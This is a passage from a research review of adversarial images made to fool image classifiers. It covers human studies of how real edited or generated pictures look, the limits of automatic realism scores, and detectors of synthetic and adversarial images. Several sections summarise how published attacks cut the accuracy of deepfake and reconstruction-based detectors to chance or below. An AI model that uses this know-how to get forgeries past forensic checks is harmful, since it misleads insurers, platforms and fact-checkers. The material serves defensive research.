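At an LPIPS of 0.7 the score is zero. Chen and colleagues included this term to stop teams from submitting other pictures found online, which would fool the classifiers but, in their view, prove nothing. Brown and colleagues' rules explicitly allowed this tactic. A picture generated from scratch would also lose points, because it would share little with the original except its subject.

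In the final stage, the organisers ran each finalist's program on 5,000 private photographs and had five people compare every successful picture with its original. If the majority thought the subject had changed, the picture scored nothing. Otherwise it scored its average quality rating divided by five, so the highest possible total was 5,000. Chen and colleagues describe a scale on which 1 is the best rating, but higher ratings earn higher scores under the formula, so the judges or the organisers must have reversed the scale.

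| Team | How it altered the photographs | Success rate, stage two | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvRandom | Smallest ℓ∞ budget, from 4 to 64 steps out of 255, that fooled a second group of classifiers | 82.8% | 2,210 |
| GoodAdv | Changed the strength of spatial frequencies, mainly high ones | 76.0% | 2,114 |
| DemiguiseWoo | Pixel changes with a penalty for LPIPS and pixel distance | 76.6% | 1,861 |
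| Advers | ℓ∞ budget of 32 steps | 80.0% | 1,816 |
| fangzheng00 | ℓ∞ budget of 16 steps | 80.0% | 1,805 |

AdvRandom won with 44% of the available points. GoodAdv seems to have come second because it fooled the classifiers more often than AdvRandom did, although Chen and colleagues credit the good visual quality of its pictures. The winning team gives the average quality of its own pictures as 2.85 out of 5 and of GoodAdv's as 2.3. Together with the final scores, these averages imply that AdvRandom fooled the classifiers about 78% of the time in the last stage and GoodAdv about 92%.

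None of the top five teams used a generative model, and three kept their changes within an ℓ∞ budget, although a larger one than researchers normally allow. The Advers team tried many methods in the first stage and settled on ℓ∞ changes because they gave a higher machine score.

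## How real the images look to people

Papers on adversarial images put different questions to human judges and often treat the answers as interchangeable. Judges may say what a picture shows, whether it looks like a real photograph, or whether it looks as though somebody has altered it. Suppose that an attacker wants a picture of a goldfinch:

| Picture | Shows a goldfinch? | Looks like a real photograph? | Looks altered? |
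|---|---|---|---|
| A careful drawing of a goldfinch | Yes | No | No |
| A photograph of a goldfinch with a purple tint | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A convincing generated photograph of a canary | No | Yes | No |

Whether a classifier has made a mistake depends only on the image's correct label. How realistic the image looks and whether the edits are visible matter when it also has to get past a person. Someone who submits a forged photograph to an insurance company cares whether people notice the edits, but a pirate who streams a boxing match past a copyright filter doesn't.

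### Telling generated digits from real ones

Song and colleagues asked crowd workers to label their generated images, and separately tested whether the images looked real. In the second test, each worker saw an adversarial digit next to an ordinary one from the dataset and had to pick the synthetic one. Someone who could see no difference would be right half the time.

The comparison attack was PGD, with a pixel budget large enough to fool each certified classifier about as often as the GAN search did. The table gives the share of pairs in which workers picked the adversarial digit.

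| Classifier under attack | GAN search | PGD with a large budget |
|---|---|---|
| Raghunathan and colleagues | 76.8% | 92.9% |
| Kolter and Wong | 78.2% | 87.6% |

If workers recognise a share d of the adversarial digits and guess on the rest, their accuracy is d + (1 − d)/2. On that assumption, they recognised 54% and 56% of the generated digits, compared with 86% and 75% of the PGD digits, so the generated digits were more convincing.

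The two columns measure slightly different things. A PGD digit is real handwriting with visible speckle, so workers only had to notice an alteration. A generated digit has no original, so they had to notice that the handwriting itself looked wrong. Song and colleagues also did not include non-adversarial digits from the same GAN for comparison, so the 76.8% could come from the attack, the GAN, or both.

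### The generator sets the ceiling

Poursaeed and colleagues tested how real the pictures from their StyleGAN attack looked to people. They gave crowd workers four sets of 2,400 pictures, mostly of rooms and other scenes, and asked whether each picture was real or generated. The sets were real photographs, ordinary StyleGAN pictures, pictures from the attack on StyleGAN's noise inputs, and pictures from the attack on its styles.

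Workers judged 74.7% of the ordinary StyleGAN pictures to be real, compared with 74.3% of the noise-attack pictures and 70.8% of the style-attack pictures. With 2,400 pictures in each set, chance would typically produce a difference of about 1.3 points. The noise attack therefore had no detectable effect on realism, while the style attack probably reduced it slightly.

Workers judged 29.2% of the style-attack images to be fake, but they would have judged about 25.3% fake without any attack. The generator, StyleGAN, therefore accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the images judged fake. An attack on generated images can at best leave them as convincing as they were, and improving the generator helps more than making the attack gentler.

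Poursaeed and colleagues' results do not establish their claim that their images look "indistinguishable from natural images". They also showed workers real photographs but do not report what share the workers judged to be real. That share could be well below 100%, because people sometimes doubt real photographs too. The StyleGAN images were almost as convincing as real photographs if workers accepted 77% of the real ones, but clearly less convincing if they accepted 95%.

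The best generated images look more realistic than they did in 2019, but diffusion models still make mistakes that people can notice. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) sorts the faults in generated pictures of people into five types: impossible anatomy, a shiny or plastic finish, objects that could not work, violations of physics, and details that clash with a culture's customs. The same study measured how accurately people detected images from three diffusion models and found that human curation affects how photorealistic the images are. This matters for attacks because an attacker can generate a hundred misclassified pictures and use only the most convincing one, whereas participants in studies of adversarial images usually rate a random sample.

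### How SCOOTER tests for visible edits

SCOOTER, the most careful human study of unrestricted attacks, covers edited photographs. Fazlija and colleagues designed it because earlier papers either used no human judges or ran studies too weak to support their claims. Participants judge whether an image looks altered, but are not asked what it shows.

In a 2024 prototype, Fazlija, Orlov and colleagues (2024), in *How Real Is Real?*, planned to have people rate images on a slider from −100 to +100 and to recruit 690 people per attack. The finished version uses a five-point scale and needs only 50 people. Each participant goes through these steps:

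1. **Colour vision.** The participant looks at five plates of coloured dots, four with a hidden digit and one without. One mistake ends the study.
2. **Comprehension.** After reading examples of common edits, the participant sees six pairs of images and must find the edited image in at least five.
3. **Rating.** The participant rates 50 real photographs and 50 adversarial images in random order, from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real).
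4. **Attention.** Six extra images test whether the participant is still concentrating. Three are badly corrupted pictures that anyone should mark as modified, and three contain a written instruction to choose a particular answer. Two failures disqualify the participant.

Across six experiments, 104 people failed the colour test, 117 failed the comprehension test and 25 failed the attention checks. All of them had told the recruitment service that they were not colourblind. Many failed the colour test because they never chose "I don't see a digit", which suggests they were careless. The 346 people who passed all three gave 34,600 ratings, half of them on real photographs.

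### Testing for sameness

Fazlija and colleagues use an equivalence test to compare people's ratings of real and adversarial images. The test starts from the assumption that the average ratings differ by more than 0.2 points. An attack passes only if the data give strong evidence that the average for adversarial images is neither more than 0.2 points higher nor more than 0.2 points lower than the average for real ones. Most statistical tests are designed to detect a difference, and when they find none, the study may simply have been too small to show it.

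Suppose that real photographs score 0.05 points higher than the adversarial images, with a standard error of 0.05. The observed gap is then three standard errors below the limit of 0.2, so the attack passes. If the standard error were 0.2, the same gap would be less than one standard error below the limit, and the attack would fail.

To choose the limit, Fazlija and colleagues drew 50 million random groups of 50 raters from each of their first three experiments and recorded the average score each group gave the real photographs. In the experiment with the widest spread, the averages ranged from 0.748 to 1.114, about 0.18 either side of the middle. The limit of 0.2 therefore reflects how much groups of raters differ, and a careful viewer might still notice a smaller gap. The choice hardly affected the results, because every attack missed the limit by a wide margin.

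### None of the six attacks passed

Fazlija and colleagues tested three attacks that change colours and three that use a diffusion model:

- SemanticAdv shifts the hue and saturation of the whole picture.
- cAdv recolours parts of the picture with a colourisation network.
- Natural Color Fool (NCF) recolours each region with colours typical of that kind of object.
- DiffAttack and ACA, the two attacks from 2023 described earlier, edit a photograph's latent vector.
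- AdvPP uses a diffusion model to sample pictures that fool the classifier and stay close in meaning to the original photograph.

All six attacked the same adversarially trained ResNet-50, starting from 2,966 photographs. People rated only the edited images that fooled it.

| Attack | Success on the classifier | Average rating, edited images | Average rating, real photographs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
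| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| SemanticAdv | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |

AdvPP had the smallest gap, but it was still more than five times the limit, and AdvPP's images scored between "unsure" and "probably modified" on average.

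The real photographs scored lower in the AdvPP and ACA experiments than in the others, although they came from the same set. Participants in those two experiments also took longer, about 23 minutes compared with 18 or 19. People seem to have become suspicious of all the images when the edits were harder to spot, so the gap between the ratings of real and edited images is a better measure than the rating of the edited images alone.

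The diffusion attacks left different traces from the colour attacks. DiffAttack changed edges in the background, made textures too smooth and garbled written text. AdvPP sharpened edges and bent background objects. ACA's images only vaguely resembled the original photographs, and their main objects looked abstract. This casts doubt on ACA's labels as well as its realism, but the participants were not asked to name the objects. Fazlija and colleagues' definition of an unrestricted adversarial example requires the label to stay the same, but they tested only whether people notice the edits.

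### Stronger attacks were easier to see

Fazlija and colleagues conclude that an attack's success on the classifier does not correlate with how unnoticeable its edits are, but their figures point to a trade-off. The most successful attack, NCF, made the most noticeable edits, and the least successful, AdvPP, made the least noticeable. Ranking the six attacks by success and by the rating of their edited images gives a correlation of −0.83, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. Six attacks are too few to be certain, but a trade-off makes sense because larger edits give an attack more ways to change the classifier's answer.

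A seventh experiment, on GA-DMI-FSA, fits the same pattern. This attack relies on transfer from other classifiers and is related to the one that won the 2021 ImageNet competition. Only 108 of its 2,966 images (3.6%) fooled the ResNet-50. Those images scored −0.52, level with AdvPP's, and the gap to the real photographs was 1.01.

The trade-off does not seem to hold between individual images from the same attack. Fazlija and colleagues compared how many of four ordinary classifiers each edited image fooled with how realistic it looked to people. The correlations ranged from −0.16 to 0.08, so images that fooled many classifiers were not noticeably easier to spot than those that fooled few.

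### How far the result applies

The participants were looking for edits. The advertisement for the study asked, "How good are you at detecting modified images?", and participants could join a leaderboard that ranked them by correct answers. Half of the photographs they rated had been edited. Someone scrolling through pictures online is much less alert, and might miss an edit that the participants caught.

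Fazlija and colleagues suggest that the edits may have looked worse than those in the original papers because the attacks had to fool an adversarially trained classifier. The same attacks might succeed with subtler edits against an undefended classifier. The original papers may also have picked flattering examples.

The participants were young, with a median age of 29, and South Africans were overrepresented. But the gaps were large in every age group and for both men and women. Loosening the comprehension test to admit seven more people changed cAdv's average rating by only about 0.02.

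### Images made from scratch

The published work appears to include no equivalent of SCOOTER for images generated from scratch. Human studies of such images, including those of NatADiff and AdvDiff, have mostly checked the images' labels.

Software testers use a related idea, validity. A picture is valid if it is the kind of input the classifier is meant to handle. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, searches with diffusion models produced up to 80% more valid pictures with the right label than simpler generators did on complex datasets such as ImageNet. On MNIST, a simple generator was good enough.

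These studies can also make images seem less ambiguous than they are. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* had 220 people assess generated images, two per image, and discarded every image on which the two disagreed. Disagreement suggests an image is ambiguous, so this removed some of the most doubtful cases.

*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts from random noise and trains a small network, attached to a diffusion model, until the picture makes the system under test fail. The paper reports that people rated these pictures up to 90% more realistic than those of rival methods. This compares them only with other generated pictures, so it does not measure how close they come to photographs.

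A version of SCOOTER for generated pictures would need two comparisons. Ratings of real photographs and ordinary generated pictures would show how much realism the generator loses, and ratings of ordinary and adversarial generated pictures would show how much the attack loses. The definition by Fazlija and colleagues could cover these comparisons with a small change, because it compares altered images with the set they came from, which can be synthetic and so could be the generator's ordinary output.

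### GPT-4o as a cheaper judge

A SCOOTER study costs about £215 per attack, so Fazlija and colleagues tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4o, a language model that can also read images, could replace the participants. They gave it similar instructions and had it rate each image separately on the same scale. Rating 2,966 images this way would cost about $4.90.

GPT-4o gave 95.8% of the real photographs a positive rating. It gave a negative rating to 94.7% of the images from NCF, 90.2% from cAdv, 89.1% from SemanticAdv and 88.7% from DiffAttack, but only 61.4% from ACA and 29.5% from AdvPP. People also found the AdvPP images hardest to spot.

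GPT-4o is useful for rejecting an attack early. If it flags nine images in ten, people will almost certainly notice the edits too. A good result means little, because GPT-4o rated the AdvPP images as probably real (0.50 on average), while people rated them −0.52. GPT-4o is also an old model, so these figures are a poor guide to what a current one would catch.

### How automatic scores work

Most attack papers rely on automatic scores, above all FID. A program computes it as follows:

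1. Run every real and every generated picture through Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and record 2,048 internal numbers, or features, for each picture.
2. For each set of pictures, compute the average of the features, m, and their covariance matrix, C, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together.
3. Compare the two sets with the formula

FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

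where Tr adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. With a single feature, the formula reduces to (m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)², where s is the standard deviation. If the real pictures have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the generated ones have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1.2, the score is 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29.

The FID formula uses only averages and spreads. Suppose that the real pictures' feature values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that half of the generated pictures have the value −1 and the other half +1. Both sets have the same mean and standard deviation, so the FID is 0, although their distributions are very different.

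The Inception Score is computed from the generated pictures alone, without comparing them to real ones. It is high when the Inception classifier confidently assigns each picture to one class and the set covers many classes. If Inception assigns every picture to a single class with probability 1 and the pictures are spread evenly over ten classes, the score is 10. An adversarial picture that Inception confidently mislabels can raise the score as much as a realistic photograph.

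The kernel inception distance (KID) compares the same Inception features in a way that does not depend on the number of pictures. LPIPS suits edited photographs but not new pictures, which have no original to be compared with.

### How well the scores match human judgement

Several studies have found that FID and people disagree:

- Zhou, Gordon and colleagues (2019), in *HYPE*, measured how easily generated faces fooled people. Their ranking of the generators had a correlation of −0.029 with the ranking by FID, where −1 would be perfect agreement because a lower FID is better. KID did better, at −0.609.
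- In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Image Synthesis with GANs* (2023), people found two versions of a GAN about equally good, while FID strongly favoured one of them.
- For *One-Step Offline Distillation of Diffusion-based Models via Koopman Modeling* (2025), researchers showed 30 people collages of faces from a slow diffusion model and from a much faster copy. The two models had clearly different FIDs, but people could hardly tell which collages looked more real.

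The HYPE result is weaker than it looks because, judging by the reported p-values, the correlations cover only about six generators, which came from two different face datasets. *Establishing an Evaluation Metric to Quantify Climate Change Image Realism* (2019) warns that automatic scores are not comparable between tasks, so mixing the datasets could hide a real relationship.

The largest study, *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023), collected 207,000 responses from over 1,000 paid participants on 41 generators and four datasets, enough to separate most of the generators by realism. The study found that FID underrates diffusion models on faces, as *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) explains. One likely reason is that Inception learned its features from ImageNet, whose thousand classes are mostly animals and objects. FID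 comparisons on face datasets, such as the CelebA comparison of AdvDiffuser with the GAN search, are therefore among the least reliable.

Developers can also lower FID without making better pictures, by choosing generated pictures so that Inception assigns them the same mix of ImageNet classes as the real set.

Many attack papers also compute FID on only about 1,000 images, whereas Zhou and colleagues followed the standard procedure of comparing 50,000 generated pictures with 50,000 real ones. FID tends to come out too high on small sets, which is probably part of why the unedited photographs in the DiffAttack comparison had an FID of 57.8. The scores are still useful for comparing attacks tested on the same photographs, but they are weak evidence of realism.

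### Automatic scores on the SCOOTER images

Fazlija and colleagues computed several automatic scores for their six attacks, including a Fréchet distance that uses the same formula as FID but takes its features from DINOv2, a newer network. Lower is better for both distances in the table. The numbers of images are approximate because they are calculated from the success rates.

| Attack | Gap in human ratings | Images | Fréchet distance | Kernel distance |
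|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 1.11 | 240 | 1,865 | 0.049 |
| ACA | 1.87 | 1,270 | 793 | 0.235 |
| SemanticAdv | 1.98 | 420 | 1,329 | 0.041 |
| DiffAttack | 2.39 | 1,340 | 696 | 0.408 |
| cAdv | 2.59 | 910 | 548 | 0.074 |
| NCF | 2.72 | 2,730 | 147 | 0.067 |

The Fréchet distance ranks the attacks in almost exactly the opposite order to people. Fazlija and colleagues take this as further evidence that automatic scores cannot replace human judges. But only successful attacks count, so the number of images differs more than tenfold between attacks, and the two attacks with the fewest images have the worst distances. A couple of hundred images are too few to estimate how hundreds of features vary together. A small set of successes may also cover fewer kinds of object than the full set of photographs, which would increase the distance even if the edits were invisible.

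The kernel distance depends less on the number of images. SemanticAdv and AdvPP have the two best scores, and their edited images were also rated highest in the six main experiments. But NCF and cAdv still score well ahead of ACA and DiffAttack, so the kernel distance only partly matches people's ratings.

Fazlija and colleagues also tested 15 scores that compare each edited image with its original, including LPIPS. TOPIQ, a neural network that rates image quality, performed best overall. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.46 for SemanticAdv and 0.27 for DiffAttack, but between −0.06 and 0.14 for the other four attacks.

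Some of this disagreement comes from noise in the human ratings. Participants gave 2,500 ratings to 1,125 DiffAttack images, about two per image, which is enough for only a rough estimate of what most people would think. But noise cannot explain the AdvPP result, because the correlation was only 0.10 even though each image received about ten ratings.

Once the edits are large enough to see, LPIPS and similar scores are therefore a poor guide to which pictures people will find suspicious.

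## Detecting the images by software

Human raters and GPT-4o can only spot visible flaws in a picture, but software can also use statistical traces that nobody would notice. Synthetic-image detectors use these traces to estimate whether a generator made the picture, and adversarial-input detectors use them to estimate whether somebody made or altered it to fool a classifier.

An ordinary generated picture of a goldfinch should trigger only a synthetic-image detector, and a photograph with adversarial noise should trigger only an adversarial-input detector. A generated goldfinch that a classifier labels "hermit crab" should trigger both.

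### Reconstruction error

*TIGA* (Du, Bao and colleagues, 2026) describes four families of synthetic-image detector. The first consists of neural networks trained on real and generated pictures, the second builds on large pre-trained models such as CLIP, and the third looks for unusual spatial frequencies. The fourth relies on reconstruction error, because a generator reproduces its own images more closely than it reproduces photographs.

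AEROBLADE, a detector from 2024, is the simplest example. It compresses the picture x with the encoder E of a model such as Stable Diffusion, expands it again with the decoder D, and measures the difference:

error = LPIPS(x, D(E(x)))

An image made by the model came out of its decoder, so the decoder can reproduce it, while a photograph may contain detail that the decoder cannot reproduce. A low reconstruction error therefore suggests that the image was generated.

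Suppose an encoder stores only the average of two neighbouring pixels, and the decoder gives both pixels that value. A generated pair of 0.6 and 0.6 comes back unchanged, while a photographed pair of 0.7 and 0.5 comes back as 0.6 and 0.6, an error of 0.1 per pixel. But a photograph of a plain wall, where neighbouring pixels are equal, also comes back unchanged, so it looks generated to a detector that relies on this error. A later detector, HFI, reduces this problem by subtracting the error on a blurred copy of the picture.

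Other detectors also use the diffusion model. DIRE inverts the picture to noise, regenerates it, and gives the pixel differences to a trained classifier. LaRE² adds noise to the compressed picture once and uses the error in the model's noise estimate.

AEROBLADE works best with the autoencoder (the encoder and decoder together) of the model that made the picture. A defender who does not know the model can try several autoencoders and use the lowest reconstruction error. Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, found that this sometimes worked less well than using the best single autoencoder. They suggest that newer autoencoders reproduce all pictures more accurately, which makes the lowest error less informative.

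### Testing a batch against clean images

An adversarial-input detector can compare incoming images with a set known to be clean. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, do this as follows:

1. Run the clean images and a batch of incoming images through the classifier and record its internal features.
2. Compute a number T that measures how much the two sets differ.
3. Pool the two sets, split them at random into groups of the original sizes, and compute T again. Repeat this many times.
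4. Raise an alarm if the real T is higher than 95% of the random ones.

If the incoming batch is clean, the real split is no different from a random one, so false alarms occur at most 5% of the time. T combines how widely the features spread across a batch with how much each image's features change when the program adds random noise. Zhou and colleagues expect the features of adversarial images to change more because these images tend to lie near the boundary between classes.

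On CIFAR-10, the test caught every batch of ten images altered by PGD within 4/255, while an earlier test that compares average features caught 29%. When the attack also tried to keep T low, the new test caught 82% of batches of ten and almost all batches of twenty. It did worse when most of the batch was harmless, raising an alarm only 35% of the time on batches of 50 images in which a fifth were adversarial.

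The result applies to a whole batch, so somebody still has to find the adversarial images. Zhou and colleagues note that detecting them one at a time is known to be nearly as hard as building a robust classifier. Their experiments also use attacks that perturb existing images rather than generated ones. A generated image that a classifier mislabels with high confidence may lie far from any class boundary, and its features could then be as stable as a photograph's.

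### Where generated images are allowed

An image made from scratch can fool a classifier and still carry traces of its generator, because the classifier's error depends on what the generator draws, while the traces come from how it draws. NatADiff steers Stable Diffusion towards a tiger that a classifier labels as toilet paper, but the same decoder still produces the pixels. The attack does not penalise a low reconstruction error. The traces could still weaken by accident, especially if the guidance hides a fine perturbation in the picture.

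An insurance company that accepts only photographs could therefore reject the tiger image without knowing whether its classifier was wrong. Rejecting every generated image doesn't work where generated images are legitimate inputs. Suppose an image-generation service runs a classifier over its own output to block forbidden content. If it makes 100,000 pictures a day and 10 of them are adversarial, a perfect synthetic-image detector flags all 100,000 and doesn't help find the 10.

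Zhou and colleagues point out that the statistical test checks whether two sets differ, not whether one is adversarial, so harmless changes in the input can also set it off. The clean set therefore has to resemble what the classifier normally receives. If it contains only photographs, a batch of harmless generated pictures may cause a false alarm. Adding ordinary generated pictures to the clean set should prevent this, but the test then has to distinguish them from adversarial ones. Zhou and colleagues did find that their measures separated adversarial batches from batches with one kind of harmless change.

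### Fake faces and a forensic classifier

Synthetic-image detectors are classifiers, so attackers can target them too. Carlini and Farid (2020), in *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, tested CNN-Detection, a ResNet-50 trained on 720,000 images, half of them real and half generated by a single GAN, ProGAN. The detector recognised images from ten other generators and still worked on images that had been blurred or JPEG-compressed.

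The results are reported as the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more likely to be fake than a randomly chosen real image. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

CNN-Detection had an AUC of 0.99 on ordinary StyleGAN faces. Carlini and Farid, who had white-box access to the detector, found one setting of StyleGAN's low-level attributes that lowered the AUC to 0.17, meaning that the detector rated the fake as more genuine in 83% of pairs of real and fake images. The setting worked for faces in general, so the attack didn't need a new search for each picture. Carlini and Farid describe the altered faces as equally photorealistic but report no test with human raters.

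This experiment is the closest of Carlini and Farid's to the latent attacks on object classifiers, and it shows that a generator's traces are not fixed. They also attacked finished images by changing their pixels. One such attack, made without access to CNN-Detection, lowered that detector's AUROC from 0.96 to 0.22. The changes needed to fool the detector were about a tenth as large as those needed to fool an ImageNet classifier. They followed the 8-by-8 grid of JPEG compression, so Carlini and Farid suspected that the detector had partly learned a quirk of its training files.

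Carlini and Farid still think such detectors are worth having, because they make a convincing fake harder and slower to produce. A fact-checker examining old news photographs also has the advantage of using detectors built after the fakes were made, but a social network has to decide within minutes.

Later attacks succeeded against newer detectors. In *AVA*, Meng, Wang and colleagues (2023) report success rates above 95% against two commercial deepfake detectors, using faces with altered attributes. Du and colleagues report strong results against several forensic detectors, using images generated from scratch with diffusion models.

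### Reconstruction-based detectors under attack

Reconstruction-based detectors might seem harder to fool, since some of them have no trained classifier. Two studies from 2026 found otherwise.

*Fragile Reconstruction* (Jiang, Yi and colleagues, April 2026) tested DIRE, LaRE² and AEROBLADE on images from four generators, including Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX. Each test set had 5,000 ImageNet photographs and 5,000 generated images. The attack altered both kinds so that the detectors would mistake each for the other. With white-box access and a perturbation budget of 8/255, it reduced the accuracy of all three detectors to almost 0%.

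When the attacker knew neither the detector nor the generator it had trained on, average accuracy was between 49% and 52%. Half the images were real, so this is no better than guessing. The detectors tended to put every image in the same category, which gives an accuracy of 50% whichever category it is. On a website, a detector that calls everything generated would block every fake but also reject every genuine photograph, while one that calls everything real would let all the fakes through.

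Jiang and colleagues also tried two defences. Purification removed the small differences that the detectors rely on, and accuracy on unattacked images fell to 62.8% for DIRE, 51.1% for LaRE² and 53.8% for AEROBLADE. Adversarial training failed for DIRE, whose accuracy under attack was at most 3.4%. LaRE² reached 23.1% to 38.5% under attack on three generators and 90.3% on FLUX, where it kept 98.1% accuracy on unattacked images. The FLUX result shows that reconstruction-based detectors can sometimes be trained to resist such attacks, although Jiang and colleagues put more weight on the failures.

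They attribute the failures to the small size of reconstruction errors. The attack changed DIRE's errors by about 90% of their original size on average. It changed LaRE²'s errors less, so LaRE²'s classifier could still learn from them.

In August, Demchenko and colleagues tested AEROBLADE, HFI and a newer detector called RDD, none of which needs training. They used 100 real photographs and 300 generated images from Midjourney, FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5, and altered only the generated ones. The AUROC generally fell to 0.5 or below with a perturbation budget of 3/255 or 4/255. Attacks aimed at one model's autoencoder also worked on detectors that used another model's autoencoder.

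With 100 real and 100 generated images per comparison, chance typically moves an AUROC near 0.5 by about 0.04. The collapse is much larger, but the small advantage reported for RDD could partly be luck. The claim that the changes are imperceptible rests only on automatic scores. At 3/255, the two attacks had LPIPS distances of about 0.24 and 0.38. The larger distance is similar to ACA's in earlier tests, and people easily noticed ACA's edits, although the two studies may have computed LPIPS differently.

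One part of RDD became more accurate as the attack got stronger. This part measures how well a diffusion model can denoise the compressed picture, and the perturbations had made the pictures less like those the model normally handles. This suggests that a detector combining several signals might catch some of the altered images.

Both studies altered finished pictures within a limit on pixel changes, and they show how easily someone can defeat these detectors on purpose. Neither used pictures designed to fool an object classifier, so they don't show how the detectors respond to an attack aimed only at a classifier.

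### Detectors tested on adversarial images

*Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct test, which ran both kinds of detector on the same adversarial images. The images came from 100 ImageNet classes. Five of the attacks use generative models to alter existing photographs. Three of these use a GAN, and the other two, DiffAttack and Diff-PGD, use a diffusion model. The table gives AUROC for telling the altered images from unaltered ones, with PGD as the pixel attack.

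| Detector | Kind | PGD | GAN attacks | DiffAttack | Diff-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-Detection | Synthetic-image | – | 0.67–0.71 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Universal-Detector | Synthetic-image | – | 0.79–0.83 | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| DIRE | Synthetic-image | – | 0.90–0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| SPAD | Adversarial-input | 0.99 | 0.90–0.94 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| EPSAD | Adversarial-input | 1.00 | 0.70–0.97 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
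| Wang and colleagues | Adversarial-input | 0.99 | 0.94–0.99 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

EPSAD was almost perfect on pixel attacks but failed on both diffusion attacks. Its score of 0.15 on Diff-PGD means it usually rated the altered images as more natural than the photographs. A likely reason is that EPSAD itself uses a diffusion model, which may score another diffusion model's output as more typical than a photograph.

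DIRE scored about 0.91 throughout, whereas Jiang and colleagues reduced its accuracy to almost zero. The attacks in the table were designed to fool an object classifier, not DIRE, which probably explains most of the difference.

Wang and colleagues trained a detector on photographs, half of them altered by adding artificial noise to the most detailed regions. It had the best score in each column of generator-based attacks, but an AUROC of 0.92 has limited practical use. If the scores of altered and unaltered images follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with that AUROC catches about 37% of altered images when it wrongly flags 1% of the others. At that setting, if one image in 1,000 is adversarial, only about one alarm in 28 is correct.

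### What a test on images made from scratch would need

There seems to be no published test of either kind of detector on images made from scratch to fool an object classifier. AdvDiff and NatADiff could supply the images, but a useful test would also need:

- An unattacked twin of each adversarial picture, as in Hu and colleagues' comparisons. Without the twins, a detector that simply recognised Stable Diffusion's output would appear to be good at finding adversarial inputs.
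- Photographs of the same subjects, saved in the same file format and size, so that the detector can't rely on compression.
- Human labels for every adversarial picture.
- Several generators, including at least one that the detector's developers did not use.
- Enough harmless images to measure a low false-alarm rate. With 100 photographs, a rate of 1% rests on a single picture. With 10,000, it rests on about 100.

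Researchers would also have to report attacks on the classifier alone separately from attacks on the classifier and detector together. Attacks on the classifier alone would show whether the generator's traces survive when the attacker ignores them, while attacks on both would show how much protection remains once the attacker knows about the detector.
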